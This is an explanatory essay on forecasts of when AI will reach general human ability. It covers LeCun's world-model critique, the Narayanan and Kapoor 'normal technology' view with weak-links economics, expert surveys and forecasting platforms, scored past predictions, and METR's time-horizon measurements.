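Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, thinks the present approach is missing something more basic. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to found a startup, AMI Labs. The company is building world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the effects of actions. He therefore has a commercial interest in being right, as do the heads of the language-model companies.

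LeCun grants that language models excel at programming and mathematics. He attributes this to the predictable sequences in such work, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report on his speech in Seoul that October. Most information in the physical world, he argues, is much harder to predict. As evidence, he points out that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere in all conditions.

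LeCun also compares the data used to train a large language model with what a young child sees, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word), or about 100 terabytes, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A child of four has received about the same amount of data through the optic nerve, which carries about two megabytes a second, over about 16,000 waking hours. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

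The arithmetic is correct, but by this measure one second of looking at a wall is equal to more than 600,000 words. Erdil remarked in 2025 that much of what a person takes in over a lifetime is redundant. People born blind also develop ordinary intelligence without any of this visual data. The calculation does help explain why teenagers need so little time to learn to drive, since they have already spent sixteen years watching things move. If that experience is the reason, an AI trained on enough video might learn to drive quickly too.

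Leading models already learn from images and sound, so the claim about text alone does not rule them out. LeCun's broader claim, that the next breakthrough will not come from language models, is easier to test. It would be seriously weakened if a system built around a language model learned to drive on any road after a few hours of practice, or if a robot controlled by one did unfamiliar household jobs without special training.

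LeCun's concession about programming and mathematics leaves open the possibility that AGI comes soon. If those skills are enough to automate AI research, language models could design the world models he thinks are necessary. Christiano instead replies that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with. If so, AI would need physical skill to replace plumbers, but not to cause most of what worries Christiano.

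### What Erdil and Kokotajlo expect in 2027

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both think the difference between 20% and something over 50% matters fairly little in practice, since either way society needs a workable plan and lacks one. They also agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty is likely to be necessary. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause development, whereas Kokotajlo fears that people will lose control of AI unless the companies slow down substantially.

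Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence in 2027. For the same year, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game on Steam and control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Besiroglu said in 2025 that he would substantially change his mind if AI finished an unfamiliar Steam game too new to have online guides. Erdil now expects AI to do something close to that within a year, but his median is still 2040.

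Erdil's predictions could come true whether his view or Kokotajlo's is right, so they will do little to show which is right. A failed prediction would be more informative. If AI still cannot beat ordinary games at the end of 2027, both men will have been too optimistic. They disagree more sharply about Kokotajlo's claim that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027.

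Sarma and colleagues suggest two earlier signs that should make people with long timelines reconsider. One is AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own, which has arguably happened where the results are easy to check. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

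## The case that even very capable AI will change the world slowly

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about when AI will be able to do people's work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that date matters much less than how quickly people and organisations put AI to use. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay that they are expanding into a book. They compare AI to electricity, which they also consider a "normal" technology, and expect AI to transform the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

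Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change does not depend on AI research stalling. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough is a reason to change one's mind about their view. AI has effects only when people use it, and better training cannot remove many of the limits on its use because they lie outside the model.

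### From method to reorganised work

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) describes four stages between the laboratory and the economy, using software engineering as the example. Researchers improve the methods, so language models get better at writing code. Companies then build products such as coding agents, which takes longer because the products have to work with customers' existing systems. In early adoption, users find out what the product is good for. Programmers at first let AI write whole programs unsupervised, found that this worked poorly for serious software, and developed more careful methods.

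The last stage is adaptation, when firms, professions and laws reorganise around the technology. Narayanan thinks it takes decades, and said in July 2026 that it had not really begun even in software. It is slow because nobody can do it alone. A programmer can pick up new habits in months, but air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

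Electricity is Narayanan's main precedent. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing only the engine with electric power, which did not work. The gains came when they realised that electricity could take power wherever they needed it, so they could arrange the machines in the order of the work. That led to the assembly line, along with new ways of hiring and training people and new labour laws. The change took 40 years. Steam had been slow too. According to an IMF (2025) article, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used it were at first a small share of the economy.

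Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ChatGPT's rapid early growth, which seems to break this pattern, shows that people tried the app, not that they changed how they work. ChatGPT apparently took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, and nearly a year after OpenAI added reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But the use of reasoning rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so a product update removed at least one barrier to diffusion.

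Unreliability may be a more stubborn barrier. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks is useful if they are always the same tasks, since an employer can give it only those. It is much less useful if it may fail at any task, without warning, 30% of the time. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concludes that an agent can currently have any two of these properties, but not all three: being general-purpose, working without supervision and doing high-stakes work. Unlike laws and habits, though, unreliability is a fault in the AI itself, so better models might remove it.

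### What Narayanan and Kapoor predict

In 2025, when the authors of *AI 2027* asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045, because they think those years depend on choices that people have yet to make. They are more definite about some other matters:

- AI will do any task that someone can specify precisely. People will do what resists specification, such as working out what to do next. Narayanan said this in an interview that appears in Kling (2026), *AI Links, 7/18/2026*.
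- For at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI.
- AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. Nor will it do meaningfully better at persuading people to act against their own interests.
- Better coding agents will not cause mass layoffs of software engineers, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), even if they write code instantly and perfectly.

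Narayanan and Kapoor have also said what would prove them wrong. In November 2025 they and three people who wrote *AI 2027* published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. If such a system is built and deployed within a decade, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself, and would then probably be entirely wrong.

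This narrows the dispute a good deal. The *AI 2027* team agreed in return that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI is close. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would need a long period of feedback from real use. They do not argue that the world would absorb it slowly. Their view therefore rests partly on a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

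Their recent forecasts of that kind have underestimated AI. Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, yet within a year of that forecast an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In July 2026 Narayanan said language models seemed nowhere close to finding surprising connections between unrelated fields. Erdil had said something similar in 2025, and by November 2026 AI's results in mathematics had made both remarks out of date. Both cases are reasons to doubt that strong AGI is far off, though neither shows that firms will reorganise quickly.

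An earlier warning sign would be firms routinely letting AI do high-stakes work with little supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor think the cases that make the news are exceptions, but they call the lack of data on this practice one of the most critical gaps.

### Weak links

Economists have a more exact argument for slow change. Charles Jones of Stanford University calls the tasks that slow down everything else weak links. Suppose a report takes a consultant 100 hours, and AI can do 90 hours of the work 100 times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9, but the other ten don't change. The report now takes 10.9 hours, so the work goes about nine times faster.

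In general, if a share f of the work goes s times faster, the whole speeds up by this factor:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law. It gives these results:

| Share of work sped up (f) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

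If f is 0.9, the gain cannot exceed 10 however fast the AI is, because the consultant still has to work ten hours. If AI learns to do nine of those ten hours of work too, f rises to 0.99, and the gain with AI that works 100 times as fast rises from 9 to 50. Once AI is fast, extending it to more of the work therefore increases the gain far more than making it faster.

Software development seems to follow this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor divide it into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone has checked and takes responsibility for. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. The formula gives that 30% increase if writing code was originally about a quarter of the work, which is close to Narayanan's estimate of a third. This is only weak evidence for the formula, because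 lines of code are a poor measure of time saved.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to the whole American economy. Their central assumption is that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task's output can make up for a shortage of another's, is below 1. This makes every task essential. Even if all tasks but one had infinite output, the remaining task would limit total output. If the elasticity is one half and each task has equal weight and fixed inputs, their equation reduces to the formula above. If the elasticity were above 1, plentiful AI work could make up for scarce human work, and the argument would be much weaker.

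Jones and Tonetti also estimated that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023. Most of the gain therefore came from raising f. They asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic", so the exact percentage deserves little trust.

In their simulations, automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation, and growth accelerates. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth still reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone. No real economy could do that, but the result shows how much the forecast depends on the assumed pace of automation.

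*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) draws the conclusion in its title from Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Jones also warns that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay the benefits, because breaking a single link can do great damage. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system would not have to wait for the rest of the economy to reorganise.

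### The reply from those who expect fast change

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers about growth to weak links. Those who expect fast change mostly accept the arithmetic but dispute how long the weak links will last. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because he or she expects automation to come earlier. Even 13% annual growth would double the economy in under six years.

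The fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It argues that AI fits into existing work much as a human colleague does. A lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal, without first rebuilding the office. This is a real difference from electricity, since an electric motor could not read the factory's instructions or ask what to do next. But an employer can use AI as a ready-made worker only if it is reliable and can learn the job, and today's agents are weak at both. The argument is much more convincing for strong AGI than for current products.

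The AI Futures Project also argues that the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI system, but doctors can open ChatGPT on their own. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for help with diagnosis. The surveys presumably asked different questions, but the gap shows that the two sides disagree about how widely AI is already used, as well as how quickly it will spread.

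AI may also speed up its own adoption. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence to help cut red tape. A system that writes software can also write the code that connects it to a hospital's records, though someone at the hospital must still agree to give it access.

New firms can organise themselves around AI from the start. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite evidence that AI makes it easier to start a business. They also mention investors who buy dental and accounting practices to rebuild them around AI, though they think this may be hype. A new firm avoids old habits and software, but it needs the same licences as its rivals and carries the same legal liability.

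The most important reply is that f keeps rising. When a machine takes over a task today, the people who did it move to whatever is still slow. Strong AGI would, by definition, be better than people at moving to those tasks too. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that once anyone can delegate a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives a firm an advantage, so human effort moves on to harder decisions. This answer holds only while people remain better than AI at the harder decisions. They also answer that societies can require by law that people stay in charge, however capable AI becomes. Such laws could keep f below 1 indefinitely if countries and companies resist the temptation to drop them to gain speed.

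### Rearranging the work

The formula can mislead because it treats a job as a fixed list of steps. If AI does the consultant's analysis almost for free, the firm might stop writing reports and instead send clients a program that answers their questions. The ten slow hours would then disappear without anyone having automated them. Similarly, when a proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, no human referee has to verify the reasoning line by line. Where a slow step cannot change, as with many clinical trials, better preparation may reduce the number of failed attempts.

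Electricity shows how large this effect can be. Someone who had applied the formula to a steam-powered factory, counting only the work of supplying power, would have missed the gains from the new layout that electricity allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite example therefore supports the case for slow change, because reorganisation took decades, but it also undermines the weak-links argument, because reorganisation raised the limit on the possible gains.

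The formula can also overstate the gain, because speeding up some steps sometimes makes the slow ones longer. Narayanan says this is arguably happening in software, where AI produces more code for people to understand and check. If the consultant must spend five extra hours checking the AI's analysis for mistakes, the report takes 15.9 hours, and the gain falls from ninefold to about sixfold.

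## What surveys and forecasters say, and how past forecasts did

The dates given so far come from a few people who have argued their case at length. Surveys, panels and forecasting websites collect dates from thousands of others, and their medians run from about 2028 to 2116. The spread reflects both real disagreement and differences in the questions people were answering.

### Surveys of AI researchers

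Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for the research group AI Impacts (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The respondents' median forecasts were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labour. Assuming that science continues undisrupted, they also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037.

A journal published the results in October 2025, but the respondents answered before the first reasoning models came out and before AI agents were much use.

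In 2022 AI Impacts asked 738 researchers almost the same questions, and their median dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation. A year later, the medians were 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for full automation. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. For the second survey, AI Impacts also widened its recruitment from two conferences to six publication venues, so a different mix of people may explain some of it. The 48-year shift suggests that few respondents had a firm view of full automation to begin with.

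AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, and a newer one that more than 1,000 researchers completed in December 2024. Todd reports that in the newest survey, the median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

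That answer was odd even at the time. HLMI has to do every task, including mathematics, so it cannot arrive before AI can solve such problems. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected HLMI in 2047, seven years before the date that respondents to the later survey gave for the mathematics. The two surveys had different respondents, so perhaps nobody contradicted themselves, but it is hard to believe that both medians reflect carefully worked-out forecasts.

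### Panels and forecasting websites

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, answering between 20 April and 11 May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

The panel's general view of AI had changed little in nine months. Its members twice rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

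Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, gives much earlier dates. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set the question that people usually cite, and about 1,800 people have answered it. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a site where people bet play money, uses the same rules. A single system must be able to:

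- talk with people for two hours, using text, images and sound, without expert judges being able to tell that it is a machine;
- control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions;
- score at least 75% in every subject of a broad academic and professional exam, and 90% on average;
- solve 90% of a set of programming problems of job-interview difficulty at the first attempt.

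Current models could probably manage the exam and the programming, so the date depends mainly on the tests involving the model car and the judges. Neither test has much to do with whether AI can run a research project or a business.

In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus put the first general AI system around fifty years away. By February 2025 the median had fallen to April 2030, with a one in four chance of a date after April 2038, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). By October 2025 it had slipped to October 2033. A copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in mid-March 2026 shows a median of September 2032, from before the mathematical results of the autumn and METR's finding about Anthropic.

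Metaculus also has an easier version of the question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In December 2024, the median forecast was 11 December 2026. Over the next ten months, it moved about eight months later, to August 2027.

Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, has by contrast brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, Croxton (2026) reported in November in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The change cuts the expected wait by more than half.

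| Who | When | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus | March 2026 | One system passes all four tests | September 2032 |
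| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |

The AI Futures Project's forecast of superhuman AI research in 2027 would come at the early end of this table.

### Why similar questions get such different answers

Different definitions explain part of the gap of nearly two decades between the Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute forecasts, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it. The Metaculus definition requires one successful demonstration, whereas the institute's panel has to agree that an affordable product beats strong professionals in every desk occupation. But the Metaculus definition also includes a robot, which should make its forecast date later, while the institute's excludes physical work.

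Even a carefully defined milestone can be described inconsistently. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to compare AI with the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote in its announcement describes the milestone as AI that outperforms "the top human performance". A panellist who used that higher standard would give a later date.

The answers on offer matter too. In another of the institute's questions, panellists had to pick a slow, moderate or rapid scenario for AI progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that nobody could choose "none of these". Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes would have been counted as endorsing it.

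Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thought the contrast between the researchers' answers of 2047 and 2116 "makes no sense". He considered 2047 late but within reason. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the framing of a question can move a forecast date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

A survey's headline year also depends on the choices analysts make. A respondent to the AI Impacts survey gives only three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must use judgement both to fit a curve through each person's points and to combine the curves. For example, if three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 20% and 10%, the mean is 40% but the median is 20%.

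Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question has had an expected year of 2036, later than any of the Metaculus medians from 2025 and 2026. One reason for the difference is that only 23 people had traded on it. Another is that an expected year is an average, and a small chance of a date near 2100 moves an average much more than a median. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of such markets, points out that the chance of AGI rises quickly until about 2029 and more slowly afterwards. This is reasonable, since not having AGI by then would suggest that it is harder to build than many people hoped.

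A group's median forecast can also change because different people join. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* avoids this problem by following individual forecasters. Their predicted dates for AGI moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. The Metaculus forecast moved in much the same way, so its shift to later dates in 2025 probably happened because forecasters changed their minds, not because different people joined.

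Incentives also differ. Company leaders benefit from predicting early dates, while a professor who predicts AGI within three years risks looking foolish if it doesn't arrive. Forecasters on Metaculus may not be scored for a very long time, since the question is scheduled to close on December 24, 2199. They have less reason to be careful with it than with a question about next year's election, which will be scored within months.

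In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues compare surveys, crowd forecasts, extrapolated trends and models based on computing power, and find that all have moved towards earlier dates in recent years. They treat agreement between independent methods as stronger evidence than any single method. But the methods are less independent than that implies, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers read the same news and often one another's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that the whole field is weak because it has almost no settled AGI forecasts to check anyone's judgement against. They also observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and use the same data often reach very different conclusions, so better definitions would not end the dispute.

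They recommend using forecasts as planners use military scenarios, to prepare for several plausible futures, and not as a date to plan around. They also warn that forecasts can change what they predict. An early date may attract investment that brings AGI closer, or alarm governments into delaying it. (Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, under the direction of the human authors, who checked and revised it.)

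### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Some forecasts of smaller steps can already be checked. In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. They came from superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and Todd himself. Many were from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he had joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
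|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
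| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Employment and economic output | Most forecasters, including Todd: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months typically took six to 18. *AI 2027*, which many readers thought wildly aggressive, underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year.

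Todd's forecasts for mathematics and programming were higher than most but still far too low. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem like Navier–Stokes by the end of 2027. His median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may have been too high. He scored five of his formal forecasts. In three, the outcome fell within his stated range, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

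He gives two explanations. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misread low test scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and a later improvement of the same size may take it from 10% to 20%, rather than 12%.

Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress supports his own view, and he chose what to score. But the Forecasting Research Institute's own results also suggest that forecasts were too slow. In spring 2026 its experts expected the 80% time horizon, then 1.5 hours, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos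 model.

The ranking of the groups may already be out of date. In that same survey, the superforecasters expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028 and the experts expected it by 2030, so the group that had predicted the slowest progress now predicted faster progress than the experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites evidence that superforecasters stay accurate over several years on geopolitical questions. But geopolitical forecasters are often right to assume that little will change, and that assumption leads to large errors when a quantity doubles every few months.

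### Predictions that came too early

Forecasters have also long made the opposite mistake of expecting AI to advance faster than it did. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That same year the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the century ended.

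More recent predictions have failed faster. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had logged 11 well-known predictions by September 2026, of which five had come due. The one success was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four failures all came too early:

- Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
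- Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code in 2025.
- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

The site's success rate of one in five is compatible with Todd's much more favorable verdict on company leaders, because the site collects the loudest predictions and grades them only as right or wrong. A forecast that comes true a year late counts the same as one that never does. Amodei's forecast, for example, was close to true inside the leading AI companies by late 2026, while Hinton's is still false five years after its deadline.

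Anthropic's forecast can soon be checked. In March 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research was sceptical of this forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* AI has arguably reached that level in mathematics, but the evidence for most other disciplines is much weaker.

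These failures are weaker evidence about AGI forecasts in general than they seem. Until AGI arrives, a forecast of its date can only be proved wrong by being too early, because nobody can yet show that a forecast of 2050 was too late. A list of failed predictions would therefore contain only early ones, even if forecasters as a whole had no bias. The list does show that very able people close to the research have been confident and wrong by decades.

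### From missed benchmarks to the date of AGI

Todd's results make a good case for moving every AGI date earlier, since the same people make both kinds of forecast, and underestimating a steep trend causes larger errors over longer periods. Suppose a forecaster thinks that an ability doubles every seven months when it really doubles every four. After five doublings the forecast is 15 months too late, and after twenty it is five years too late. The researchers' date of 2054 for a famous mathematical problem was also a long-range forecast, and it was nearly three decades too late.

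The argument against expecting AGI sooner is that forecasters were wrong about tests such as FrontierMath, which consist of problems with answers that a computer can check. AI improves fastest on such problems, but the date of AGI depends on the abilities that improve most slowly. Most forecasters were right about employment and economic output, which depend on whole jobs. Revenue is stronger evidence than test scores because customers pay for real use, but a company can earn a great deal from a tool that does only part of a job.

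The misses may also share a cause. If progress sped up in 2024 and most people didn't believe it, that one error would have made forecasts for mathematics, programming and time horizons all wrong. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 AI milestones and found them "just right" on the whole. Since researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress, no fixed correction can be applied to their forecasts.

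A rough calculation shows how much depends on the choice of record. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI 24 years away, assuming it comes this century. Suppose AGI arrives ahead of that forecast by the same proportion as some earlier event arrived ahead of its own:

| Earlier forecast | Actual wait, compared with the forecast | 2050 becomes |
|---|---|---|
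| Effects on employment and output | About the same | 2050 |
| Todd's 97% on FrontierMath | About a fifth | 2031 |
| Researchers' date for a famous mathematical problem | About a seventeenth | Late 2027 |

The forecasting record doesn't show which row to use. If AGI mostly requires more of what AI already does well, the lower rows are the better guide, but if it requires learning a job over months, the top row may be. AI had almost reached the expert panel's year-end forecast for time horizons before the survey closed. That is a good reason to doubt that the panel's date of 2050 reflects special knowledge of the obstacles, but a much weaker reason to expect AGI in 2027.

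## Whether test results show AI nearing general human ability

Almost every forecast of an early AGI draws on METR's time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that researchers, engineers and businesspeople widely share the chart of these horizons, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR's method for calculating each point shows that the chart measures something much narrower than whether AI can replace those workers.

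### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's main suite contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as fast as they can, usually with about four attempts per task. It drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR lacked valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

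The model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If p is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log2(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A better model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are four to one in favor of success.

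Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are two to one at eight hours and four to one at four hours, so its 80% horizon is four hours. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes. The model could therefore finish a two-day project half the time and still need someone to check its ten-minute tasks. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

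A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

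### The trend and the latest readings

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure in March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added tasks, removed flawed ones and found a faster recent pace, with the horizon doubling every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024. Part of the change came from the new tasks, since the old suite had given a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

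| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The margin for Opus 4.6 given in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) is so wide because the model failed too few tasks to locate its limit precisely. It solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the suite that take eight hours or more. When METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in May, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

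By June, capability tests alone could no longer establish an upper limit on what the strongest models could do. METR (2026) could not set one for Mythos 5 after running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied partly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. Outsiders therefore have less independent evidence about the strongest models than they had about weaker ones.

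In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast was that models would manage 24-hour tasks by the end of 2026, with only a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. The new tasks let METR measure stronger models, but for most of them, the time a person would need is an estimate.

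Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were unusually slow or fast. This would shift every model's horizon by the same proportion, so the doubling time would not change. The trend would be wrong, however, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

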